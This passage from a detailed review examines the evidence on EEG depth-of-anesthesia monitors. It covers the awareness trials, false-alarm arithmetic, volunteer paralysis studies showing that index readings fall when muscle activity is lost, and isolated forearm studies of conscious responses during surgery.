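They also object that several of the trials compared alarms more than ways of treating patients. Anesthetists in the BIS groups had a number and a target but no standard steps to take in response. BAG-RECALL presented its protocol as a rough guide and named two conflicting purposes for the index, giving enough anesthetic and safely reducing the average dose. An anesthetist who uses the number mainly to cut the dose may cause awareness. In BAG-RECALL the two groups received similar doses on average, though the index could still have led anesthetists to cut the dose for a few patients.

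The gas groups may have had better care than patients get elsewhere. Berger-Estilita and colleagues write that anesthesia machines don't routinely come with a low-gas alarm already set, that many clinicians don't know how to set one, and that some avoid alarms because there are already too many.

Critics had made a similar complaint after B-Unaware, saying that the gas protocol did not reflect ordinary practice. Avidan and colleagues replied that the protocol was simple and free, and that a monitor proposed for widespread use must beat the best simple alternative, not just usual care. That is a good reply for a hospital deciding what to buy, but B-Aware is the more relevant trial for a patient whose hospital has neither bought the monitor nor set the alarm.

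Neither B-Unaware nor BAG-RECALL had a group with no protocol, so equal results could mean that both alarms prevent awareness or that neither does. The planners had expected several cases per 1,000, so the low rates in both groups suggest that the alarms, or the extra vigilance that came with them, helped. But that expectation came from other hospitals and patients. Michigan's accidental control group also suggests a benefit, but patients were not assigned to it at random.

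### The 2026 case for routine monitoring

Berger-Estilita and colleagues make the fullest recent case for recording every anesthetized patient's EEG, and their case does not depend on preventing awareness. They argue that a monitor should measure something important that the anesthetist can change, and that using it should improve outcomes. They think the EEG clearly meets the first requirement, and that critics hold it to a stricter standard on outcomes than they apply to other monitors.

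Their best example is blood pressure. In a trial published in 2025, patients whose clinicians acted early to prevent low blood pressure during surgery did no better than patients whose clinicians treated it when it appeared. Anesthetists still measure blood pressure. They also still use heart rate, even though a rate of 90 can be too high in one patient and fine in another. Berger-Estilita and colleagues add that people fault the EEG for failing to predict movement but seldom fault blood pressure for failing to predict consciousness, although anesthetists use it to do so.

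The comparison is fair but limited. A sudden fall in blood pressure is itself an emergency, and an anesthetist can confirm it by measuring again or feeling the pulse. A rise in the index may not mean that the patient is waking, and if the patient is paralyzed there is usually no way to check.

Berger-Estilita and colleagues concede that index values overlap between patients in different clinical states and that no threshold guarantees unconsciousness. They want anesthetists to read the raw waveform and a spectrogram, which charts the power at each frequency over time, and to use the index only as a summary. This would avoid some of the index's errors, but the awareness trials did not test it, including B-Aware, the trial most favorable to monitoring.

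They attribute the slow uptake to poor training in reading the EEG, rival devices with different indices, the cost of sensors, and habit. Medical schools teach the electrocardiogram but generally not the EEG.

They also describe the monitor as low-risk. It is physically low-risk, since it is a sticker on the forehead, but a wrong reading can do harm if the anesthetist acts on it. One of the NAP5 patients woke on a low dose of gas that the anesthetist had chosen partly because the index was below 60. Anyone arguing for monitoring everybody has to count patients like that one.

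### Anesthesia without gas

The argument is different when the anesthetic is given entirely into a vein, because there is no exhaled gas to measure as a cheap alternative to the monitor. According to the WFSA tutorial, anesthetists in some places do not routinely use computed estimates of the propofol concentration, and patients differ widely in how much they need. An estimate also cannot detect that the line has come out of the vein.

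The main evidence comes from a Chinese trial that Zhang and colleagues published in 2011. They enrolled 5,228 adults having total intravenous anesthesia and guided the dose by BIS in 2,919 of them. Four of these patients had confirmed awareness (0.14%), compared with 15 of the 2,309 in the control group (0.65%), a reduction of 78%. This result is firmer than B-Aware's, which would lose statistical significance if a single case moved between groups. The same change here would leave a p-value of about 0.02.

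However, the trial's groups differed by 610 people, and an even random allocation of 5,228 people would almost never produce so large a difference. Either the researchers did not aim for equal groups, or patients dropped out of one group more than the other, which could bias the result. The trial was double-blind according to its title, but anesthetists who adjusted the drug by the index must have known they were doing so. According to the WFSA tutorial, the findings are reassuring, but no other randomized trial has repeated them.

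Guidelines mostly follow this evidence. Most recommend EEG monitoring only in selected settings, such as intravenous anesthesia with a paralyzing drug, according to Berger-Estilita and colleagues, who cite the 2021 monitoring standards of the British Association of Anaesthetists and its 2019 guidelines on intravenous anesthesia, written with a specialist society. International standards from the World Health Organization and the WFSA treat monitors of circulation and breathing as essential and leave the EEG optional.

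Whether intravenous anesthesia causes more awareness than gas remains uncertain. In *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery*, Jhanji, Booth and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,508 British patients aged 50 or over to propofol or gas. Clinicians chose what monitoring to use. Two patients had certain or probable awareness, both in the propofol group. Two cases would fall in the same group by chance half the time, so the trial adds very little evidence about awareness.

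A larger American trial called THRIVE should do better. The University of California, San Francisco describes a plan to randomize 13,000 patients to intravenous propofol or gas. One aim is to determine whether propofol raises the risk of awareness by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The investigators call that increase small, but two extra cases per 1,000 would double or triple the rate that interview studies usually find.

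BiotechHunter's *Trajectories of Recovery After Intravenous Propofol Versus Inhaled VolatilE Anesthesia Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists THRIVE as still recruiting and due to finish its main data collection in July 2027. The trial has no awareness results yet. Those results will concern the choice of drug, because the trial does not randomize patients to have a monitor or go without one.

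### How many alarms are true

The rarity of awareness limits how useful even a good alarm can be. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients is aware, about the rate in the Michigan trial, and that a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% (it sounds for 90% of aware patients) and a specificity of 95% (it stays silent for 95% of the others). The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the index.

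Among 100,000 patients, 100 are aware and the alarm sounds for 90 of them. The other 99,900 are not aware, and the alarm sounds for 5% of these, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are true is

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

So fewer than 2 alarms in 100 come from an aware patient. Even a monitor that never missed a case would barely change this, because only 100 of its 5,095 alarms, still under 2%, would be true. Specificity matters much more than sensitivity because so many patients are not aware that their false alarms far outnumber the true ones.

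| Aware patients | Specificity | True alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

The last row shows why it makes sense to monitor high-risk patients first. When awareness is ten times as common, about eight times as large a share of the same device's alarms are true.

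Real alarms probably do worse than the illustration, because an operation lasts hours and each minute is another chance for a false reading. In B-Aware, readings above 60 were common and rarely meant awareness. The gas alarm has the same problem. If nearly a third of B-Unaware's patients averaged less than 0.7 MAC, that is about 600 people, of whom three, or 1 in 200, were definitely aware.

An alarm that is nearly always wrong can still be worth having if responding to it is easy and does little harm. The anesthetist can check the vaporizer, look at the patient and turn up the drug. In the illustration there are about 55 needless responses for each useful one, and each needless response may lead to a little more anesthetic, a dip in blood pressure or a slower awakening. The greater danger is that staff stop responding, as people tend to do when alarms are usually false.

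By contrast, a silent alarm is reassuring in the illustration, since only 10 of the 94,915 patients for whom it stays quiet are aware, or about 1 in 9,500. But the risk without any monitor was already only 1 in 1,000, so an anesthetist who assumed that every patient was unconscious would be right 99.9% of the time. A monitor can therefore seem very reliable in daily use while missing a large share of the aware patients.

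### Avoiding too much anesthetic

Advocates of the monitors now put more weight on preventing excessively deep anesthesia, a use that doesn't depend on finding one aware patient among a thousand. In B-Unaware, patients who spent longer with an index below 45 were more likely to die later, whatever their dose, though this may be because frail patients have lower readings. The main hope has been to prevent delirium, an acute confusion common in older people after surgery. Berger-Estilita and colleagues cite a planned sub-study of the Balanced trial, in which avoiding deep anesthesia reduced delirium, and pooled analyses that point the same way for older or high-risk patients. They acknowledge that the large trials disagree. EEG guidance shortens the time that brain activity is suppressed, but it has not consistently reduced delirium. One of the large trials was ENGAGES-Canada, in older adults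 having heart surgery. WashU's *Multicenter clinical study supports safety of deep general anesthesia* (2024) reports its researchers' conclusion that the pain and inflammation of surgery are likelier causes of delirium than the anesthetic. The better-supported benefits are modest. According to the Cochrane figures in the WFSA tutorial, patients whose anesthesia is guided by the index receive less anesthetic, open their eyes two or three minutes sooner and leave the recovery area about seven minutes earlier than patients monitored by clinical signs alone.

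## Volunteers paralyzed while awake: monitors that reported anesthesia

Researchers can find out what a depth monitor reads in a conscious, paralyzed person by giving healthy volunteers a paralyzing drug and no anesthetic. The volunteers are certainly awake, so any reading in the range for surgery is a miss, meaning that it indicates unconsciousness in a conscious person. The awareness trials cannot show this, because nobody in the operating room knows at the time that a paralyzed patient is conscious.

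Anesthetists had partly paralyzed awake volunteers long before there were depth monitors. The newsletter article *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes a 1970 study in which ten volunteers took a small dose of a paralyzing drug so that researchers could test nerve stimulation as a measure of paralysis. In 1989 another team partly paralyzed six people, including themselves, to test how well they could still swallow and keep their airways open.

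### Three researchers test the index on themselves

In 2003 Messner and colleagues gave three of their own team succinylcholine, a short-acting paralyzing drug, with no sedative. The bispectral index started at 96 or 97. It dropped as facial muscle activity fell, with lowest readings ranging from 9 to 64 across the three, and recovered as the paralysis wore off.

A reading of 9 is lower than any surgery requires. By Humphreys's rule for the bottom of the scale, it corresponds to an EEG that is flat about 80% of the time, a sign of very deep anesthesia or severe brain injury. Messner's team did not keep the raw EEG, so nobody can check what the monitor was responding to. They also used an early version of the software (3.31) and tested only three people. The experiment showed that an awake person could have a low index, but not how often this happens or whether newer monitors had the same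 problem.

### Ten volunteers and two monitors

Peter Schuller, an anesthetist in Cairns, Australia, repeated the experiment with his colleagues in 2013 and published the results in 2015. ANZCTR's *B-AWAKE* (2013), the study's clinical trial registry entry, describes a plan to give ten healthy volunteers succinylcholine in one session and rocuronium, a longer-acting paralyzing drug, in another at least two weeks later. The researchers would end the second session by giving sugammadex, which reverses rocuronium. They could not use a placebo because everyone in the room can tell at once when a person has been given succinylcholine.

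The volunteers were all anesthesia staff. A cuff kept the paralyzing drug out of one forearm, so they could answer questions with hand signals and show they were awake. Each wore sensors for two BIS monitors, both models then in use, and a separate 22-channel EEG.

The index dropped at once to around 80, stayed there for several minutes, and then fell sharply, to as low as 44 on one monitor and 47 on the other. In some volunteers it remained below 60 for minutes at a time. It returned to normal only after the volunteers could move again. The two drugs had similar effects, and neither monitor was consistently better.

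The plateau near 80 is close to 78, one of the points where Lee and colleagues found that the monitor seems to switch equations. The sharp fall may therefore come from the monitor switching equations, though this is only a guess.

Typical readings were much higher than these lowest ones. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* gives the median during paralysis as 66 after succinylcholine (the middle half of readings ran from 60 to 75) and 73 after rocuronium (66 to 77). Most of the time, the index was above the surgical target but well below the 90s expected of an alert person. In the 1997 calibration study, half of the volunteers were unresponsive at about 65, a reading at which Schuller's volunteers could still follow instructions.

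The main improvement on Messner's experiment is the 22-channel EEG recording. After paralysis, the signals from muscles and eye movements disappeared, but the recording was otherwise unchanged. The volunteers' brains were still producing the EEG of awake people while the index fell.

### The same recordings on rival monitors

Schuller's team kept the EEG recordings, so they could test other monitors without paralyzing anyone again. They played the recordings into each monitor through a calibrated electronic system, as though the device were connected to a volunteer's forehead.

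GE's Entropy monitor scores how irregular the EEG is. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, report that its main index fell below 60 in nine of ten succinylcholine recordings and eight of nine rocuronium recordings. As with BIS, the index did not recover until the volunteer could move.

The researchers also played each recording 30 times, and the Entropy readings varied between replays of the same recording. They attribute most of the variation to an internal cycle in the device, so the reading depends partly on where in the cycle a given stretch of EEG arrives.

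The Conox monitor has one index for consciousness and another for the response to painful stimuli. Schuller and colleagues (2025) found that the consciousness index fell below 60 in 15 of the 19 recordings and the pain index in 11. During paralysis, 42% of all consciousness readings were below 60, a level that supposedly indicates anesthesia.

The three monitors process the EEG differently, so a quirk of one company's algorithm is an unlikely explanation. But the evidence comes from only ten people, and any peculiarity of their recordings would have affected all three monitors. The most likely common cause is the loss of muscle activity from the forehead signal, as described earlier for BIS.

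### What the volunteers felt

Paralyzing drugs had been in use for more than 70 years when *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) described what the ten volunteers had gone through. In accounts quoted in *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, succinylcholine felt like "a profound heaviness throughout the body", while rocuronium was "indistinguishable from lying comfortably at rest". Anxiety was common, and one volunteer said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die".

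The volunteers understood the drugs, had agreed to take them, and could signal to colleagues beside them. Their accounts suggest that NAP5's advice to explain and reassure has limits, since at least one of them panicked despite a complete explanation. Schuller and colleagues ask readers to imagine the same experience in an unprepared patient who has no way to control it.

Partial paralysis can also be hard to bear. In a recent breathing study described in *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, Snoek and colleagues gave healthy volunteers just enough rocuronium to cause symptoms such as double vision, and six withdrew because of panic or discomfort.

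### Separating awareness from muscle activity

Schuller's experiments tested finished monitors, so they could not show whether some other feature of the EEG would have indicated that the volunteers were awake. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such features, and later 55, on recordings of six volunteers in three conditions.

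| Condition | Muscle activity | Conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Yes | Yes |
| Awake and paralyzed | No | Yes, confirmed by hand signals |
| Sedated and paralyzed | No | Presumably not |

Researchers usually test a proposed measure of consciousness by comparing awake people with anesthetized or sleeping ones. Awake people also have more muscle tone, so a measure can pass that test by detecting muscle activity. Paralyzing awake volunteers separates the two possibilities because it removes the muscle activity but leaves them conscious. A true measure of consciousness should stay the same when they are paralyzed and change when propofol makes them unconscious while still paralyzed. A measure that drops with paralysis and stays level with propofol is detecting muscle activity.

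A team at Flinders University in Adelaide had made the recordings nearly 20 years earlier, between 2006 and 2008, for other research, and had never analyzed the sedated part. Ten people volunteered, but four could not tolerate having a breathing device in the throat while awake. The remaining six were five men and one woman, aged 40 to 73.

Each volunteer sat in a room shielded from electrical interference, wearing a cap with more than 100 electrodes. After a recording at rest, an anesthetist inflated a cuff on one arm and injected the paralyzing drug cisatracurium. The volunteers communicated with the hand below the cuff for up to 18 minutes, about as long as an arm can safely go without blood. Then the team released the cuff and started propofol, partly so the volunteers could tolerate the ventilator until the paralysis wore off.

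Halder and colleagues took two minutes of EEG from each volunteer in each condition and cut it into overlapping five-second epochs, giving 282 epochs per condition across the six volunteers. For each measure, they trained a classifier, a program that learns a dividing line between two groups, to tell awake epochs from sedated ones. They trained it on five volunteers and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each volunteer had been left out once. They used epochs from the awake paralyzed state only for testing, where the correct label was "aware".

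| Measure | Awake epochs labeled aware | Sedated epochs labeled unaware | Awake paralyzed epochs labeled aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity (variety of patterns in the signal) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamma power (26–45 Hz) | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| Steepness of the spectrum, 20–40 Hz | 100% | 98% | 15% |
| Outflow (how strongly each site appears to drive the others, 8–12 Hz) | 85% | 94% | 20% |
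| Beta power (13–26 Hz) | 99% | 96% | 33% |
| Frequency of the alpha peak | 64% | 59% | 58% |
| Delta power (1–3.5 Hz) | 89% | 85% | 71% |
| Steepness of the spectrum, 1–20 Hz | 89% | 96% | 80% |
| Theta power (3.5–8 Hz) | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| Alpha power (8–13 Hz) | 98% | 93% | 93% |

The measures at the top of the table are among the best at the usual comparison, awake versus sedated, but the worst at recognizing an awake person who is paralyzed. Lempel-Ziv complexity classified almost every epoch correctly in that comparison, but it labeled every awake paralyzed epoch unaware. Alpha power mislabeled 7% of the awake paralyzed epochs.

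Averages over all the electrodes show how this happens. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns in a signal and is higher for irregular signals, was 0.84 in the awake volunteers, 0.62 after paralysis and 0.55 after sedation. About three-quarters of the fall therefore happened before anyone received propofol. A classifier trained only on 0.84 and 0.55 would put its threshold about halfway between them, near 0.70, and would label 0.62 as unaware. The real classifier used each electrode separately, but the problem is the same.

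Alpha power, by contrast, changed about eight times as much under propofol as under paralysis on a logarithmic scale (0.57 versus 0.07). Alpha waves have lower frequencies than most muscle activity, so paralyzing the muscles barely affects the measurement.

The location of the signal change also suggests that it came from muscle. Complexity fell most at the electrodes around the edge of the scalp, which are nearest the large muscles of the head. An alternative explanation is that paralysis makes the brain less alert, because muscles normally send it signals that help keep it awake. But a fall in alertness would not obviously affect the signal most near the muscles, and Schuller's raw EEGs showed no sign of reduced alertness.

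The researchers had built one of the failed measures, outflow, on slow frequencies in the hope of avoiding interference from muscle activity, but it classified only a fifth of the epochs in which volunteers were paralyzed and awake as awake. In the wider set of 55 measures, the spectral edge frequency, which BIS monitors show beside the index, classified 4% of them correctly.

The best measures in that set used power between 1 and 20 Hz and had overall accuracies of 93% and 95%. These figures are probably too high, because the best of 55 measures tested on six people will have done well partly by luck.

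### How far the result goes

Six people are too few to measure any of these percentages precisely. Epochs from the same person resemble each other, so the effective sample size is closer to six than to 282. The 95% confidence interval for the share of awake paralyzed epochs recognized is 0 to 39% for Lempel-Ziv complexity and 44 to 97% for alpha power. Even 39% would be a poor result for a monitor, so the finding that Lempel-Ziv complexity failed is secure. The finding that alpha power succeeded is less certain, because its true rate could be 50% or lower.

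The sedated condition is the weakest part of the experiment. Halder and colleagues gave the volunteers enough propofol to tolerate the breathing device, which is deep sedation but less than a surgical dose. One volunteer needed repeated increases because he showed signs of being too lightly sedated, and another had high blood pressure throughout. With the cuff off, nobody could signal, so they could not confirm that anyone was unconscious. All six volunteers remembered nothing, but propofol causes amnesia. One also received the drug that reverses paralysis before the sedated recording, so some muscle activity may have returned.

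These doubts affect only the finding that alpha power works. If some sedated volunteers were still conscious, alpha power was detecting propofol rather than unconsciousness. The finding that most measures mislabel an awake paralyzed person doesn't depend on whether the sedated volunteers were unconscious, because the awake volunteers proved that they were awake.

It may be detecting propofol, since other anesthetics produce the frontal alpha rhythm less reliably. Halder and colleagues cite a study in which 4% of patients given the gases sevoflurane or desflurane had no alpha rhythm. They see no theoretical reason why this rhythm should mark awareness, and they warn against generalizing from one drug.

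The training data may also have made the classifiers look worse than real monitors. Everyone in the sedated condition was fully paralyzed, so muscle activity separated the two training states almost perfectly. The volunteers whose recordings were used to calibrate the commercial monitors could move, and unconscious people who can move keep a little muscle tone, so a formula fitted to their data would probably rely less on muscle activity. This could explain why Schuller's volunteers typically had BIS readings of 66 or 73, a partial failure, while the classifiers based on Lempel-Ziv complexity failed completely. But errors remained even when Halder and colleagues included recordings of awake paralyzed people in the training data, which suggests that the awake and sedated paralyzed states overlap on some measures.

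### The reply from surgical patients

*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* sets out the case for the monitors. At least six clinical trials found less awareness when anesthetists used BIS, and those trials did not exclude paralyzed patients. In B-Aware, all patients were due to receive a paralyzing drug. If paralysis made BIS useless, it is hard to see how BIS could have prevented awareness. The article adds that awareness does occur at readings below 60 but seems to be uncommon.

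It also points to studies in which paralysis made little difference to the readings of anesthetized patients. *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index* (Jin, Baik and colleagues, 2021) supports this with a randomized trial in Seoul. The researchers held propofol steady at the dose where each patient stopped responding to commands. Over the next three minutes, before any paralyzing drug, the average index fell from 76 to 62 and the muscle signal fell too. They then injected 19 patients with rocuronium and 18 with salt water. The index kept falling in both groups, with no significant difference between them at any point. At the end of surgery, reversing the paralysis in patients with readings of 40 to 55 made no difference either. Muscle activity mattered when the patients were awake. Closing their eyes lowered the average index by about six points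 and reduced the muscle signal.

The two sets of findings are compatible because an anesthetized patient's forehead muscles are already relaxed, which leaves little muscle activity for paralysis to remove. The studies of anesthetized patients show that paralysis does not lower an already low reading. They did not test the danger in surgery, which is that a paralyzed patient wakes and the reading does not rise enough.

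Kang, Scott and colleagues came closer to testing it in *Changes of BIS and AEPex at the return of consciousness during emergence*. They kept the paralyzing drug out of one forearm in 15 patients, turned off the propofol after surgery, and recorded the index as the patients regained consciousness with the rest of the body still paralyzed. The average index rose significantly. Because the facial muscles were paralyzed, the rise must have come mostly from the brain, which is good evidence that the index retains some information without muscle activity. But some conscious patients had the same index as some unconscious ones. The patients were also waking because the drug was wearing off, which changes the EEG in the way the monitor is designed to detect. A patient roused by the surgeon at a steady dose might be harder to detect.

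The trials counted remembered awareness, while the volunteer studies checked readings against people known to be awake, so a monitor can do well in the trials and badly in the volunteer studies. The typical awake paralyzed volunteer had a reading between 60 and 80, and an anesthetist aiming for 40 to 60 would respond by giving more drug. Using the monitor would then have prevented awareness, even though its reading was much too low for someone awake.

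That protection is likely to be weaker in surgery. Schuller's volunteers had no anesthetic in their bodies, and some still had readings in the 40s. A patient who wakes during an operation usually has some anesthetic in their body, which slows the EEG and lowers the index further. Paralysis and the anesthetic together could put a conscious patient's index inside the target range. The woman in B-Aware who was aware during heart surgery at readings of 55 to 59 may be an example.

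*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* also argues that anesthetists have used deep paralysis routinely since sugammadex made even profound paralysis easy to reverse, and that there are no anecdotal signs of more awareness. It concedes that an increase might go unnoticed without a study designed to look for it. NAP5 supports this, since it received reports from only about one aware patient in 40.

The reply shows that the index has some value in paralyzed patients, but not that a paralyzed patient with an index of 55 is unconscious. The newsletter's author proposes a trial comparing awareness with and without monitoring in patients who stay deeply paralyzed throughout the anesthetic. Like the earlier trials, it would count only awareness that patients remember.

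### Detecting the attempt to move

An awake patient whose muscles are paralyzed may still be trying to move. When a person moves a hand, EEG rhythms over the part of the cortex that controls it weaken, then rebound when the movement stops. *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block* (Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the same pattern appears when the muscles cannot respond.

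Four volunteers in their twenties moved one hand for three seconds whenever they heard a cue, then rested. The researchers then put a tight cuff on the arm and injected rocuronium below it, which paralyzed only the forearm. The volunteers kept trying to make the same movement. A classifier distinguished attempts from rest with 81% accuracy using 30 electrodes and 84% using nine, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained it on real movements and tested it on attempted ones, accuracy was 79% and 77%, so a patient could calibrate the system before surgery by moving normally.

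Each decision used about six seconds of EEG. An accuracy near 80% would produce far too many false alarms over a long operation, but when Blokland and colleagues pooled about a minute of data, they detected 87.5% of attempts with no false alarms. They chose the alarm threshold using the same four people's data, so the method would probably do worse on a new patient.

The approach has an advantage over a depth index because it looks for something a conscious patient does and compares the patient with their own earlier recordings. But the test was much easier than surgery because the volunteers were fully awake, had no anesthetic, and moved on cue. They also kept normal muscle tone in the face and scalp, so the experiment did not remove the interference that misled the other measures, although the classifier used frequencies below 24 Hz and favored the area over the motor cortex. A patient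 who woke and did not try to move might never trigger the alarm. Blokland and colleagues also accept that an attempt to move may not prove a patient is conscious.

Surgeons cannot know when a patient will try to move, so researchers in Belgium and France have since used a painless electrical pulse to the median nerve at the wrist as a timing signal. The pulse produces a regular response in the motor cortex, and an intention to move changes that response. According to *Median Nerve Stimulation to Detect Awake and Anesthetized States with Riemannian Classifiers*, this improves detection by 18% compared with a system that has no timing signal. In *Detection of Motor Cerebral Activity After Median Nerve Stimulation During General Anesthesia*, Rimbert, Lelarge and colleagues (2023) published a plan to use the method on patients under general anesthesia.

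The team has reported one result from surgical patients, in which a classifier distinguished 13 people's responses to the pulse before surgery from their responses under propofol with 97% accuracy. Nearly every measure in Halder's experiment passed the same comparison, and passing it does not show that the classifier would recognize a patient who was paralyzed and awake. *STIM-PSI*, a trial at Brugmann University Hospital in Brussels that began in October 2025 with a planned enrollment of 48 patients, will compare the brain's response to the pulse with SedLine, another commercial depth monitor. According to its registry entry, data are still lacking on whether the response persists under general anesthesia.

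Halder and colleagues discuss other methods that muscle activity probably affects less. One stimulates the cortex with magnetic pulses and measures the complexity of the brain's response. This separates conscious from unconscious people very well in the laboratory, but each reading takes about 100 pulses, so the method is too slow to catch an awakening that lasts a minute or two.

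## The isolated forearm: patients who answer during anesthesia

The cuff that let paralyzed volunteers signal with one hand can do the same for surgical patients. Researchers can use this isolated forearm technique to check a depth monitor's readings during an operation. It tests for consciousness at the time, without relying on memory, and finds far more conscious patients than interviews do. Hardly any of them remember being conscious, and anesthetists disagree about how much their responses matter.

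### How the technique works

The anesthetist M. E. Tunstall introduced the technique in 1977 to detect wakefulness during cesarean sections, and the basic method has changed little since. University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2*, the protocol for a later international study, gives the steps:

1. The researchers check that the patient can follow the commands while awake.
2. The anesthetist gives the anesthetic, then inflates a blood pressure cuff around one forearm to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat). No blood can now reach the hand.
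3. The anesthetist injects the paralyzing drug, which reaches every muscle except those beyond the cuff.
4. Just before the breathing tube goes in, a researcher says the patient's name and asks for a squeeze of the hand.
5. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher starts a longer series of commands, including one to squeeze twice if in pain.
6. A nerve stimulator confirms that the hand can still move. Otherwise a still hand might only mean that the drug had leaked past the cuff.
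7. After 20 minutes, before the lack of blood can harm the arm, the anesthetist lets the cuff down.

For long operations, the anesthetist I. F. Russell devised a cycle that Pandit and Nimmo describe in NAP5's chapter on monitoring. The anesthetist deflates the cuff after 20 minutes, when little of the drug is still circulating, so the hand stays usable. The anesthetist reinflates it before each further dose and keeps it inflated for another 20 minutes.

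A patient who moves a hand after a command may not have understood it, because unconscious patients have reflexes and any movement can coincide with a command. Russell therefore gave a second, different command to any patient who moved. The ConsCIOUS2 researchers also tried a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients squeezed after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Since four patients moved only after the nonsense, perhaps four of the 13 moved after the command without understanding it. Most of the responses were probably genuine, but a squeeze followed by a correct response to a second command is stronger evidence than a single squeeze.

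The technique can also miss conscious patients. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, warn that a patient may hear the instruction but be unable to squeeze, especially if the forearm is weak or non-dominant. The technique cannot detect a patient who is dreaming, or one who wakes and drifts off again between commands.

Few anesthetists use the isolated forearm technique outside research. Pandit and Nimmo report that only 14 of more than 8,500 senior anesthetists in the UK ever did. They suggest that the others may be unfamiliar with it, find it a distraction, or doubt its value.

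### How many patients respond

The best estimate for ordinary care comes from *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), a study by Robert Sanders and colleagues at six hospitals. They tested 260 adults just after intubation. Twelve responded (4.6%, 95% confidence interval about 2 to 8%), and five of them signaled pain. None of the 253 patients they questioned afterward remembered anything from the operation. For comparison, interviews after surgery usually find one or two patients per 1,000 who remember being conscious.

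The responders averaged 39 years old and the others 51, so the team's next study, ConsCIOUS2, enrolled only people aged 18 to 40. Of the 338 who completed it, 37 (11%) responded. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that nearly half of the responders signaled pain. No participant remembered the commands, though one clearly recalled the surgery. Women responded more often than men (13% against 6%). The university says they were three times as likely to respond, but this overstates an odds ratio of 2.7.

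In both studies, patients were less likely to respond if they received a continuous anesthetic between the first injection and the breathing tube. Their odds of responding were about 80% lower in the 2017 study, where the continuous anesthetic was a gas, and 57% lower in ConsCIOUS2. Anesthetists chose the method, so other differences between the patients could have contributed, but the result fits the gap that NAP5 found between the injected drug and the gas. ConsCIOUS2 excluded patients who needed a rapid induction, which was common among the NAP5 patients who woke at that stage, so its 11% response rate may be too low for young adults as a whole.

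Linassi and colleagues pooled 22 studies and found a much higher rate, with 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responding at some point before the end of surgery. Grouping the studies in their table by type of operation explains part of the gap.

| Studies | Patients | Responded |
|---|---|---|
| Cesarean sections | 385 | 202 (52%) |
| Other surgery, without the 2017 cohort | 486 | 179 (37%) |
| The 2017 cohort | 260 | 12 (4.6%) |
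| All | 1,131 | 393 (34.8%) |

Cesarean patients are young women whose anesthetists traditionally keep doses low, and they make up a third of the patients but half of the responders. In *Survey on the adequacy of depth of anaesthesia with bispectral index*, Zand, Hadavi and colleagues (2014) tested 61 women who were receiving the gas sevoflurane during cesareans. According to the pooled table, 24 responded, but only two of them more than ten minutes after the anesthetic began.

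The usual explanation for the high rates, light dosing, is probably right, but the pooled analysis does not show this clearly. Two of the reviewers, who did not know the results, rated 16 of the 34 drug regimens as light. Patients responded in 43% of cases under those regimens and 31% under the rest. Without the 2017 cohort, however, the second figure rises to 44% and the difference disappears.

The ratings seem to have been lenient. The reviewers rated one study as adequate even though its patients responded at a typical isoflurane concentration of about 0.3 MAC, close to the level at which half of people answer a voice even without surgery. The recall rate is better evidence that these were not ordinary anesthetics. In the pooled studies, researchers asked 485 patients about recall, and 30 (6.2%) remembered their surgery, at least 30 times the usual rate. In one study, 23 of 32 patients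 responded under a combination of the sedative midazolam and the opioid alfentanil. Russell, who ran that study, called the result "general amnesia" rather than general anesthesia.

Response rates under individual regimens ranged from 0 of 68 patients to 47 of 50, so an average across all regimens does not describe any patient's risk. The 2017 figure is a better guide to current practice, but it covers only the minutes around intubation, and there is no equally good estimate for the hours of surgery that follow.

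### Testing BIS against the hand

Russell compared the bispectral index with the isolated forearm technique in two groups of women having major gynecological surgery. In *The ability of bispectral index to detect intra-operative wakefulness during isoflurane/air anaesthesia* (2013), he adjusted the gas to keep the index between 55 and 60, the top of the target range, while a recording gave the women commands. He did the same with propofol and an opioid in *The ability of bispectral index to detect intra-operative wakefulness during total intravenous anaesthesia* (2013).

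| | Isoflurane | Propofol |
|---|---|---|
| Women tested | 34 | 22 |
| Women who responded | 11 | 16 |
| Total responses | 32 | 80 |
| Responses when the index indicated consciousness | 17 (53%) | 47 (59%) |
| Times the index indicated consciousness without a response | 660 | 220 |
| Share of these indications that came with a response | 3% | 18% |
| Median index at a response (range) | 60 (36–83) | 61 (37–80) |
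| Median index when eyes opened after surgery | 77 | 75 |

The index carried some information, but it missed more than 40% of the responses in each study. Under propofol, it indicated consciousness at 59% of the responses and at 15% of the times when a woman did not respond. Under isoflurane, the figures were 53% and 31%, which would be of little use to an anesthetist.

The study was a demanding test of the monitor because Russell deliberately kept the index just below the level that signals a possible awakening, so small fluctuations decided whether a response counted as detected. An anesthetist aiming for 45 would presumably have given more drug and seen fewer responses. Some of the 880 apparent false alarms may also have come from women who were conscious but did not squeeze. However, these objections do not explain the responses at readings in the 30s, which are below the target range.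 An anesthetist also could not have solved the problem by learning each patient's own threshold, because the reading varied between responses even in the same woman.

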